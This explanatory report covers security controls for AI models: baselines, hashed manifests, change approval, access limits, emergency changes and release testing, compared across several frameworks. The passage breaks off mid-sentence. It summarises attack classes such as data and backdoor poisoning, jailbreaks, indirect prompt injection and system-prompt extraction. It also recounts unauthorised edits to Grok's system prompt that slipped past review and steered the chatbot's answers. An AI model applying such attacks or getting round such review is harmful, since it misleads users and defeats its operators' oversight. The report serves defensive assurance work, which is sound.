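# Security controls for AI models: managing changes, penetration testing and access to training, validation and test data

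## What the controls protect, and which frameworks require them

An assurance framework is a published set of requirements that an outside assessor can check an organisation against. A requirement usually calls for a control, a technical or organisational measure that reduces a particular risk. Hospitals, banks and government agencies have long asked software suppliers for evidence that they meet such requirements before signing a contract. Over the past few years, standards bodies, certification companies and lawmakers have extended this practice to AI, some by writing new frameworks and others by adding AI requirements to existing ones.

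Three kinds of control recur across these frameworks, though the level of detail varies widely. Organisations must record, test and approve changes to a model in use. They must have testers attack the model before and after release, and limit who can read or alter the data used to train, tune and test it.

Model providers and deployers share the work of securing AI models. A provider trains a model and supplies it to others, and a deployer runs a model, its own or a supplier's, in a product or process. Training a large language model costs so much that most organisations will end up running someone else's, as Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at the US research non-profit MITRE note in *SAFE-AI*, a guide to securing systems that contain AI.

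### From datasets to live use

One case that NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, uses in its planning is a model that screens job applicants. The employer or its supplier gathers past applications and labels each with its outcome. Most of these become training data. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to make its errors on this data as small as possible. The developers use a separate portion, the validation data, to choose between versions, and they keep the test data aside to measure the version they chose. The finished model then scores new applicants. In NIST's example, the employer also updates the model after interviews and hires, so results from live use become training data and applicants indirectly contribute to the next version.

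Models that generate text go through more stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST reference work on attacks against AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the open internet. One estimate cited there is 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of example answers. Next, they ask people to compare outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the main model to give answers that people like. Finally, the provider either publishes the weights for download or keeps them and lets customers send queries over the internet.

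The deployer adds a configuration. Its main part is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before the user's input. Many deployers also connect the model to company documents so it can look things up before answering (retrieval-augmented generation), and some give it tools for browsing the web or running commands. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in steps is called an agent.

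Attackers can exploit each of these parts. The data is exposed because so much of it is outside the developer's control. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker who buys some of the domains can substitute other pages without access to the developer's computers. Someone who can modify the weights can fine-tune away the refusals that the provider trained in, and someone who only has a copy of an open model can search it for inputs that also work against closed ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change what the product does without modifying the weights.

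The live interface is open by design. Large language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defend against SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation.

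### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to give later standards a common vocabulary. They sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to put a system out of service, make it produce errors, obtain private information or, with generative models, unlock uses that the owner has blocked.

- Data poisoning: an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves.
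- Targeted poisoning: the attacker chooses poisoned examples that change the model's behaviour on a few particular inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning: the attacker trains in a trigger, such as a phrase, that switches on the unwanted behaviour whenever it turns up in an input.
- Model poisoning: the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, or offers a doctored model for others to build on.
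- Evasion: the attacker makes small changes to an input so that a live model gets it wrong in the way the attacker wants.
- Membership inference: someone who can query the model works out whether a particular record was in its training data.
- Training data extraction: the attacker prompts a generative model into reproducing material it learned from.
- Model extraction: the attacker sends queries designed to recover a model's architecture or parameters.
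- Direct prompting attack: a user writes input that overrides the developer's instructions or gets round the model's restrictions (a jailbreak).
- Indirect prompt injection: the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read while serving someone else.
- Energy-latency attack: the attacker sends inputs that use up so much computation that the service suffers for everyone.

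Each of the three kinds of control applies fairly clearly to particular threats on this list. Restricting access to data helps protect against poisoning and leaks of training records. Requiring approval for changes helps protect against tampered weights and unnoticed edits to the configuration. Only testing helps much against evasion and prompting attacks, because the attacker needs only an ordinary user's access or a web page that the model will read. The controls still leave some gaps. For example, strict permissions on a company's own copy of a dataset don't protect against a page that someone poisoned before the company collected it.

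The taxonomy leaves out ordinary intrusions, such as a break-in on the server that hosts the model, which can let a thief copy the weights without model extraction. AI frameworks therefore tend to build on general security requirements. NIST's planned AI controls, for instance, are written for organisations that already have the agency's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place.

### Why ordinary software controls fit only partly

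Much of conventional IT security applies to AI systems, since they run on familiar servers and networks. The model itself is harder to review. A reviewer can read a proposed change to ordinary software and form a view of what it will do, but a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote. Kressel and colleagues call such models essentially opaque to the organisations that acquire them, and warn that assessors who built their criteria on traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI.

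A small change can also have wide effects. HITRUST, an American certification body, says it has separate AI requirements partly because changes to training data, deliberate or accidental, can fundamentally alter how a system performs. The same is true of configuration, because one sentence added to a system prompt becomes part of the input for every answer the product gives.

Generative models are also hard to test because their tasks often have no single correct output. A tester can compare a payroll program's output with the one right answer for each employee, but a request to summarise a customer's complaint has many acceptable answers, and a generative model may give a different one each time. HITRUST notes that this randomness challenges long-standing methods of software quality assurance. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev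 and colleagues find no comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and they cite results that limit how effective common defences can be. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can undo them. An evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

Kressel and colleagues add a less obvious problem with how information moves between environments. Companies usually move code and data from a loosely guarded development environment to a well-guarded live one. A model that reads sensitive records without updating its weights retains nothing from them. If its weights are updated on those records, its owner has to assume that the model now contains them and that carefully chosen prompts could extract them, so the weights become sensitive information. A firm that fine-tunes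 a model on live customer data and then returns it to its developers for debugging has therefore moved the customer data into the development environment too, whatever its access rules for the original files.

### The frameworks by kind

The frameworks differ in what they cover and in who has to follow them.

| Kind | Example | What it covers | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control catalogue with certification | HITRUST AI Security Certification | A deployed AI system and its platform | Nobody, unless a customer demands it |
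| Cloud control matrix | Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | AI services and the cloud beneath them | Nobody, unless a customer demands it |
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001, often with 27001 | How an organisation governs its AI | Nobody, unless a customer demands it |
| Auditor's report | SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Nobody, unless a customer demands it |
| Government catalogue | NIST SP 800-53 and its planned AI overlays | Information systems of all sorts | US federal agencies generally follow the catalogue |
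| Technical standard | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems from design to retirement | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it |
| Law | EU AI Act | AI systems by risk; general-purpose models | Firms within its scope |

HITRUST's scheme is the most prescriptive of those that lead to a certificate. It adds as many as 44 AI requirements, depending on the system, to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, and links them to a list of 13 threats. The 44 include change control over models, security evaluations such as red teaming, and restricted access to AI data. The certificate lasts as long as the general assessment it builds on, which is one year for the two lighter versions and two years for the fullest.

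The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, one of which covers model security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A company can get a Level 1 listing in the alliance's public registry by answering a questionnaire about itself, with no audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which extends the company's existing audit under ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, according to the alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

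Bregkou also compares the matrix with other frameworks. Of its 247 objectives, 145 have a full counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 but only 50 have one in the EU AI Act, and 85 have no counterpart in the Act. The comparison doesn't cover requirements in the Act that the matrix lacks, so it doesn't show whether a company that meets all 247 objectives would satisfy the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as ISO/IEC 27001 is for information security. A certificate shows that the management system exists and runs, but not whether a given model withstands attack. Before the standard came out, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot that assessed the organisation in one track and reviewed individual AI products in another. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, describes the pilot and warns about cheap certificates from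 unaccredited firms, whose competence and impartiality no outside body has tested.

In a SOC 2 audit, which predates the current wave of AI, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls and writes a report that the company shows to customers. The Cloud Security Alliance now offers a version that adds its AI matrix to the audit. In practice, the weak point of such documents is their age. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* describes buyers routinely accepting SOC 2 reports and summaries of penetration tests that are months or years old by the time a deal closes. If a supplier replaces its model several times a year, an old report may cover a model that is no longer in use.

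NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, was not written with AI in mind. NIST is adapting it through overlays, which are selections of controls from the catalogue, with changes and extra guidance for one technology or setting. The January 2026 plan has five volumes: an overview and one each for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. An annotated outline for predictive AI already proposes controls on baseline configuration, configuration change, penetration testing and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

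Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but its January outline moved the first two drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026, but the page lists nothing newer than the January outline. The page has a new name because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Since January, NIST has finished other documents, including revised requirements for protecting sensitive government information at contractors (May) and revised guidance on system security plans (June), but these deal with information systems in general. The agency still intends to complete the overlays in 2027, resources permitting.

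ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, published its standard sooner. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is dated December 2025, though IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) gives the publication date as 15 January 2026. It sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and national standards organisations voted to approve it. An earlier specification, published in April 2025, divided the same number of principles into 72 items that an organisation could track individually (ETSI, 2025). The catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, links the new standard to no EU directive or regulation (EVS, 2025), so a company should probably not expect following it alone to count as compliance with the AI Act.

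### What is voluntary and what binds

Most of these frameworks are legally voluntary. NIST's attack taxonomy carries a notice that it creates no legal requirement, and organisations "are not required to use" the overlays. In practice, the pressure to comply comes from contracts. A hospital can make a HITRUST certificate a condition of purchase, which gives the supplier a duty to the hospital but not to the state.

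Governments use the same mechanism. According to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, the US Department of War took 24 controls from a 2021 NIST publication and required them for the highest level of its contractor certification scheme. NIST revised that publication in May 2026, but contractors seeking the certificate must still meet the 2021 text until the department changes its rules. The binding version is the one named in the contract or rule, which can be years older than the current one.

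Courts and regulators may also give voluntary texts some weight. NIST has a preliminary draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as the measure of reasonable care. This is a forecast by lawyers, and no ruling supports it yet.

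The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The dates do not depend on the completion of technical standards, so a delay in the standards will not by itself give companies more time. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and a public summary of training content, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Its AI Office can now carry out inspections, demand information and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing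 infringements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How duties divide between provider and deployer

The model provider controls the training data and the weights, while the deployer controls the system prompt, the connected documents and tools, and its own users' access. Frameworks roughly follow this division, but they differ in exactly how they divide these responsibilities and in how they use the word "provider".

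The Cloud Security Alliance separates five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists some duties that the first three share, including an independent assessment at least once a year. Other duties are specific to model providers, whose assessments should focus on the quality of training data, bias and the robustness of the model.

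HITRUST certifies what it calls AI providers, which are mostly deployers in the sense used here, meaning companies that run AI inside a product they offer. A developer that builds a model but does not operate it cannot get the certificate. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor qualifies with a product that analyses customer reviews using an OpenAI model the vendor has never fine-tuned. For controls it cannot carry out, such as protecting the model's training data, the vendor would look to "inherit" them from OpenAI, which means relying on the supplier's assessed controls in place of its own. Inheritance saves small companies a lot of work, but their assurance is then only as good as the supplier's.

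The AI Act also places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the firms that use them. For example, they must make sure that the staff who oversee such a system are competent to do so (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), a deployer can become a provider under the Act without training a model, by putting its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use.

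HITRUST and the AI Act can treat the same process very differently. In another of HITRUST's examples, staff at an online job board manually paste résumés into a commercial chatbot, with standard prompts, to decide which candidates go forward. HITRUST would turn the board away because it has an AI-assisted process but no AI system of its own. The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and from December 2027 a European job board that worked this way might well take on a provider's duties.

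## Recording model versions and approving changes

The company responsible for a model can't control changes to it without knowing exactly what is running. Engineers call the recorded, approved state of a system its baseline. A model's baseline has to include everything that affects its answers, and much of that is outside the weights.

### What belongs in the baseline

In ordinary IT, a baseline lists things like program versions and server settings. NIST's control CM-2 requires organisations to keep one and to update it whenever they install or upgrade a component. In its January 2026 outline, NIST warns that companies' existing baselines may leave out machine-learning libraries and model architectures, and extends the control to data and pipeline configurations and to the model's own configuration. The Cloud Security Alliance's more specific guidelines for auditing model providers, under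 control CCC-06, also cover tokenizers, compressed copies of a model and the scores a model must reach before release.

A deployer has to add the parts it controls, chiefly the system prompt. For a typical language-model product, that gives eight items:

- Weights: the exact file, plus any quantised copy, in which the developer has rounded the numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantised copies can behave differently from the original, so each needs its own entry.
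- Code: the architecture, the training program with its settings, and the software that serves the model.
- Data snapshot: a frozen copy of the training, validation and test data. A folder of support tickets will have different contents next month.
- Preprocessing: the scripts that clean, filter and split the data. Two teams that filter the same raw files differently will train different models.
- Tokenizer: the component that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. If an engineer pairs the weights with the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong numbers and its output can turn into nonsense.
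- System prompt: its full wording, with any template that inserts text into it.
- Safety filters: the separate programs or models that screen inputs and outputs, and the settings at which they block.
- Evaluation thresholds: the scores that decide whether a version may go live. Without a record, someone working to a deadline can lower the bar and leave no trace.

A company that wants to be able to restore a model version exactly must keep its weights, because training again with the same code and data usually gives different ones. Training involves random choices, and parallel processors add up numbers in varying orders. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that developers recorded random seeds, training settings and infrastructure. Reusing these brings a rerun closer to the original.

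Under an optional extension to NIST's CM-2, an organisation keeps a set number of earlier baselines so that it can return to one. NIST leaves each organisation to choose the number. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, reprints NIST's current text in *Configuration Management (CM)* and doesn't set a number either.

### Hashes, signatures and the model registry

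A list of eight items is only useful if someone can check that the live system matches it, which engineers do with cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a 100-gigabyte weights file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

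A company can tie the whole baseline together in four steps:

1. The release software computes a hash for each item.
2. It writes the hashes into one short file, the manifest, with the version's name and the number of the change record that approved it.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed this exact text.
4. Each server that loads the model recomputes the hashes and refuses to start if any of them differs from the manifest.

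A hash alone protects against accidental changes, but not against an insider who can replace both the file and the stored hash. A signature protects against that insider only while the private key is safe, so a careful company lets only the release software use the key, and only after the release is approved. Signing also doesn't detect problems that were in the model before it was signed. If someone poisoned the training data, the signature will still be valid and every server will load the poisoned model.

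Many products build the system prompt for each conversation from a template, the date and details about the customer, so the final text never matches a stored hash. The company can instead hash the template and the program that fills it in, and log the text the model received.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on backdoors and on models that someone has secretly trained to serve their own interests, recommends that NIST write voluntary standards for the most advanced developers. The standards would cover model versioning and fingerprinting, checks on the integrity of weights, and attestation of the model and its system prompt. Attestation means that a running system produces evidence that lets an outsider check what it has loaded. None of the change-control clauses discussed below requires attestation.

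The manifests usually go into a model registry, a database that holds an entry for every version with its files, test results and status (for example candidate, live or retired). The Cloud Security Alliance gives MLflow and DVC, two widely used tools, as examples. It asks auditors to look for storage that prevents anyone from overwriting a released model, and to compare the registry with training-run databases, deployment logs and published model descriptions. A model that appears in the deployment logs but not in the registry probably reached customers without a record.

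### From request to release

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces NIST's explanation of change control, which runs from proposal and justification through testing and review to a decision. For example, suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant whose safety filter blocks any message about overdoses. Pharmacists complain that it also blocks routine questions about maximum doses, and an engineer proposes making the filter less sensitive.

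Under CM-3, the chain should have decided in advance which kinds of change need review. It would do better to sort changes by what they affect than by their size. This change alters a single number, and many IT departments approve small edits with little review, but NIST's 2026 outline notes that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". NIST wrote this about predictive models, though the point applies at least as strongly to language models and their prompts.

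The next step is impact analysis. CM-4 requires organisations to assess the security and privacy effects of a change before they make it, and the outline extends the analysis to the data pipeline, the model's behaviour and overall risk. In this case, the analyst finds that the filter also stops the assistant from discussing lethal doses with members of the public, some of whom may be in danger. The engineer narrows the proposal so that the new setting applies only to logged-in pharmacists.

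The team then tests the revised change, preferably in an environment separate from the live one, and sends the results to whoever decides on the change. In larger organisations this is a change advisory board, and an extension to CM-3 requires security and privacy representatives on it. For a full model release, the Cloud Security Alliance expects approval from research and product leads, governance and ethics boards, and the security, legal and safety teams. A change to a pharmacy's filter setting is unlikely to need all of these approvers, and the alliance's guidelines allow approval requirements to differ by component.

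After approval, the deployment software makes the change and notifies the people responsible. The team then checks that the affected controls still work, which is another extension of CM-4. In this case, someone without a pharmacist's login should try the blocked questions again. The chain updates the baseline and keeps the record for a period it sets.

FedRAMP sorts cloud services into classes, and the page marks which of these controls it requires for classes B, C and D, of which D is the strictest. Services in all three classes must keep a baseline, analyse the impact of changes and restrict who can make them, but formal change control under CM-3 begins at class C. Only class D requires a separate test environment and software that blocks a change until the approvals arrive. NIST's AI outline proposes a separate test environment for moderate-impact AI systems too, so AI may face a stricter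 rule than ordinary software of the same sensitivity.

### What each framework counts as a change

HITRUST's requirement, numbered 06.09bAISecSystem.1, is the most compact. It applies to changes to AI models, including new versions and switches to a different model, and HITRUST divides it into four elements:

- Documentation: the organisation consistently records each change.
- Testing: it tests each change.
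- Approval: someone approves each change.
- Release notes: when it upgrades a model that an outside supplier developed, the organisation obtains and reads the supplier's description of the update.

Documentation, testing and approval must all follow the organisation's own software change policy and come before deployment. HITRUST sets no minimum score and names no approver, so the strength of the control depends a lot on that policy. The requirement is part of every HITRUST AI security assessment, whatever the model's origin or design, but it may not apply if the organisation deployed no new model or version in the past 12 months. On a literal reading, a company that kept the same model for a year but rewrote its system prompt every week could ask for an exemption.

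The Cloud Security Alliance covers this subject in several controls. CCC-03 requires a change management procedure, and auditors check that the organisation is as strict with systems that third parties manage as with its own. CCC-04 requires authorisation before anyone adds, removes or updates an asset. CCC-06 requires baselines, which the organisation must review at least once a year and after any significant change. For this control, auditors pick recent or risky changes and trace each one from the approved record to the linked versions of code, data and weights, then to the test results compared with those of the previous version, and then to what the provider released. CCC-08 covers exceptions, including emergencies.

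The older frameworks have much shorter clauses. According to Cyberday's *CC8.1*, the SOC 2 criterion requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". ISO/IEC 27001's control A.8.32 requires only that changes to information systems and processing facilities follow change management procedures.

ISO/IEC 42001 groups the controls in A.6.2 by stage. AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body that compared the standard with its own testing framework, lists their titles, which run from requirements and design documentation through verification and deployment to operation. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*, note that these controls place requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined". The standard's main text also has a general clause on controlling planned changes and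 reviewing the consequences of unintended ones.

| Clause | What it covers | Names prompts, data or filters? |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST 06.09bAISecSystem.1 | New model versions and replacement models | None of them |
| Cloud Security Alliance CCC-04 and CCC-06, with auditing guidelines | Architecture, training data, weights, tokenizers, safety filters, thresholds, runtime settings | Data and filters |
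| NIST CM-2 and CM-4, with the 2026 outline | Infrastructure, software, data pipelines, model configuration | Data |
| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Infrastructure, data, software, procedures | Data |
| ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.32 | Information systems and facilities | None of them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2 | The AI system, stage by stage | None of them |

The frameworks largely agree that a company should document a change, check it, get approval and then release it, so the company can reuse evidence across them. Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions For Change* matches NIST's CM-5 to A.8.32, to CCC-03 and CCC-04, and to the deployment control in ISO/IEC 42001. But a match only means that two clauses cover the same subject, and an auditor might ask for much more under one than under the other.

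No clause in the table names the system prompt. Most auditors would probably treat it as software or runtime configuration, and reasonably so, but a company that wanted to leave it out could dispute this. ETSI's standard is clearer because one of its principles covers documenting data, models and prompts together. A deployer that uses any of the other frameworks should include prompts in its own change policy. Even then, a HITRUST assessment of model changes would cover prompts only if the assessor read "changes to AI models" broadly.

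### Who may alter a live model

Reviewing changes achieves little if an engineer can bypass the review by logging in to the live server. NIST's CM-5 therefore requires organisations to define and enforce limits on who can make changes, and one of its extensions covers restricting privileges in the live environment and rechecking them regularly.

HITRUST covers access to deployed models in a separate requirement, 11.01cAISecSystem.7. The organisation must apply least privilege to all access, whether to read or modify a model, and follow its own rules for approving, revoking and periodically reviewing that access. Logins must use multi-factor authentication or something about as strong. The requirement also covers the model's safety and security systems, so it applies to filters, which the change requirement doesn't mention.

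Separation of duties goes further than least privilege by dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to separate research from production engineering, and data curation from model deployment. It also wants safety to be evaluated by people other than those who optimise performance, who have an interest in a favourable result. Its auditors list every person and automated system that can modify a sampled model, including training pipelines and deployment tools. They then test whether someone without permission can start a retraining run.

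Accounts used by automated systems need careful control because they often have more permissions than any employee's account. If a training pipeline and the live service share one account, an attacker who takes over the pipeline can overwrite the live model. NIST's outline suggests separate accounts for training pipelines, live services and monitoring agents, each with access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

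The strongest form of change approval is dual authorisation, in which two qualified people must approve and carry out a change and both are accountable for it, according to the NIST text in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*. NIST also suggests rotating these duties among different people to make collusion harder. No FedRAMP class requires dual authorisation, and NIST's provisional list of controls for predictive AI leaves it out.

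*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, is at the strict end of the guidance. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's catalogue to protect model weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND chose the controls to block 31 kinds of attack that it considers highly feasible, and thinks a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months.

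RAND's aim there is to protect weights, and the usual worry is theft. A separate RAND guide recommends encrypting weights and limiting access by role, mainly to stop people from extracting or copying a model. Protecting weights from tampering requires separate permissions, because an evaluator may need to read them but has no reason to overwrite them.

### Emergency changes

Some changes can't wait for a board meeting, for example when a model starts revealing one customer's details to another or a newly published jailbreak works on every attempt. CCC-08 requires the organisation to define in advance what counts as an emergency and who can authorise an emergency change. In an emergency, approval may come after the change is made.

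For each exception, the Cloud Security Alliance's auditors then check for evidence that the matter was urgent, such as test results or customer reports, and that staff considered alternatives, such as restricting a feature instead of replacing the model. The change should have stayed within the approved scope and duration. Afterwards, the team should run the full tests it skipped, complete the paperwork and close the exception. Auditors also look for patterns across exceptions, because a team that declares an emergency every month is probably using the procedure to avoid review.

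An emergency route deliberately bypasses some controls, so a company should keep it narrow. One sensible limit is to let on-call staff restore an approved version or switch off a feature on their own, but require a second person's approval for anything new. Those two actions either return the system to a state that someone has already reviewed or reduce what it does.

### The edits to Grok's system prompt

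In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that someone had got round its review process for prompt changes.

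xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Newsday reported that prompts appeared on GitHub that Thursday. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would have stopped it.

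Enforcement seems to have been missing. A written procedure, which is most of what CM-3 requires in its basic form, did not prevent the edit, but software that blocks the deployment of unapproved prompts might have. An assessor who sampled xAI's change records would probably have missed the edit, since someone who bypasses the process is unlikely to file a record. Comparing the records with deployment logs, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, would be more likely to reveal it.

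In February 2025, users had noticed an earlier edit of this kind, an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said the company reverted it once people pointed it out. He argued that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompts. Seeing the prompts did help users catch the edit, but only after it was live.

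The July incident raises more doubt about the measures xAI had announced in May. Grok posted antisemitic replies, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that a code update on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours. The software developer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the behaviour was missing from the history of its published prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

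So the public repository was not a baseline in the sense used here, because nothing tied it to the running system. Reviewing edits to the prompt file would not have been enough, since this change came through other code. xAI needed to compare the text Grok actually received with an approved version. CCC-07 in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix covers this kind of check by requiring organisations to detect departures from the baseline and send an alert. Auditors test this by introducing a mismatch on purpose and seeing whether the alert arrives.

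### A complete change record

The following record is invented, but it contains what an assessor under any of these frameworks would look for. A broadband company runs a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model that it fine-tuned on past support chats. From 1 November 2026, customers will get an automatic credit after 24 hours without service instead of 48.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | CR-118, assistant version 3.2 to version 3.3 |
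| Requested | 5 October 2026, by the head of support |
| Reason | Version 3.2 learned the 48-hour rule from old chats |
| Alternative tried | State the new rule in the system prompt only. The model still quoted 48 hours in 38 of 200 test chats |
| Change | Keep the prompt edit and fine-tune again. Remove 740 of the 5,740 training chats, which quote the old rule, and add 1,200 new ones, for a total of 6,200 |
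| Impact analysis | The new chats contain names and addresses, so the privacy officer requires masking before training. Fine-tuning may weaken refusals. The account-lookup tool is unaffected |
| First candidate | Rejected 16 October. It revealed another customer's details in 9 of 300 attempts (3%), and the limit is 1% |
| Second candidate | Passed 23 October, after the team rebalanced the examples within the same total. It revealed details in 2 of 300 attempts (0.7%) and quoted the old rule in none of 200 chats |
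| Approved | 26 October, by the product owner, security lead and privacy officer, none of whom worked on the training |
| Release | 1 November: 10% of chats at 00:05, all chats at 18:00. Nobody can qualify under the new rule before 2 November |
| Return point | Version 3.2, with all files kept. The on-call engineer may switch back alone |
| Closed | 10 November, after hash checks on all 12 servers and a review of complaints |

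The record links to the signed manifests of both versions. Only the opening characters of each hash appear here.

| Item | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3a | 41c7 |
| Code | b20e | b20e |
| Data snapshot | 77d1 | e85b |
| Preprocessing | 0c94 | 5a16 |
| Tokenizer | d3f8 | d3f8 |
| System prompt | 62ab | 18fe |
| Safety filters | a7c0 | a7c0 |
| Evaluation thresholds | 3e59 | 3e59 |

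An approver can learn much from the second table without understanding the model. The preprocessing hash differs because the team added the masking that the privacy officer required. If the hash had stayed the same, the names and addresses would probably have gone into the training data. The thresholds match, so nobody loosened the 1% limit to help the second candidate pass.

The record should also include the rejected candidate. Without it, a later reader would see only the version that passed and would not know that this kind of fine-tuning had once made the assistant leak customer details, a problem to check for when the refund rules next change. HITRUST's element on release notes doesn't apply because the company kept the same base model. An auditor who computes the hash of the live weights on any of the 12 servers should get a value beginning with 41c7.

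## Testing a changed model, releasing it in stages and rolling it back

The broadband company could reject its first candidate because it had set a limit on leaks before it ran the test. A limit like this belongs to a release gate, the set of tests and approvals that a changed model must pass before it goes live. Several Cloud Security Alliance controls cover parts of this gate. AIS-05 requires criteria for accepting upgrades and new versions, and auditors look for a document describing what changed since the previous version. Under AIS-03, they check that the provider uses defined metrics to decide whether to promote a version or roll it back. They also sample models to confirm that each went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. None of these controls sets a minimum score, and neither does HITRUST's requirement.

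### What a release gate measures

A gate for a language-model product usually measures task performance, safety behaviour, resistance to attack and cost. Suppose the broadband company later wants to cut its computing bill by replacing version 3.3 with a quantised copy, version 3.4. The company runs both versions on the same test cases.

| Measure | Test | Version 3.3 (live) | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
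| Task performance | 1,000 support questions with agreed answers | 912 passed | 894 passed |
| Safety: harmful requests | 400 requests it should refuse | 392 refused | 391 refused |
| Safety: harmless requests | 400 similar-looking requests it should answer | 388 answered | 389 answered |
| Security | 300 attempts to obtain another customer's details | 2 succeeded | 2 succeeded |
| Cost | Average computing cost per chat | 1.8 cents | 1.2 cents |

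The harmless requests are there because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

The company needs both fixed limits and a comparison with the live version. If it only required 850 passes out of 1,000, version 3.4 would pass easily and nobody would notice that it is worse than the live version. If it only compared each version with the previous one, it could approve ten small declines in a row and end up with a much worse product.

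### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Version 3.4 passes 18 fewer support questions than version 3.3, and the company has to decide whether that reflects a real decline or luck. It should start by comparing the two versions' results on each question. Both versions passed 882 questions and both failed 76, so these 958 don't help to show which version is better. Version 3.4 failed 30 questions that version 3.3 had passed, and passed 12 that version 3.3 had failed.

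If the two versions were equally good, each of those 42 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, so the company would expect about 21 of each. In 1947 the American psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test of how surprising an uneven split is:

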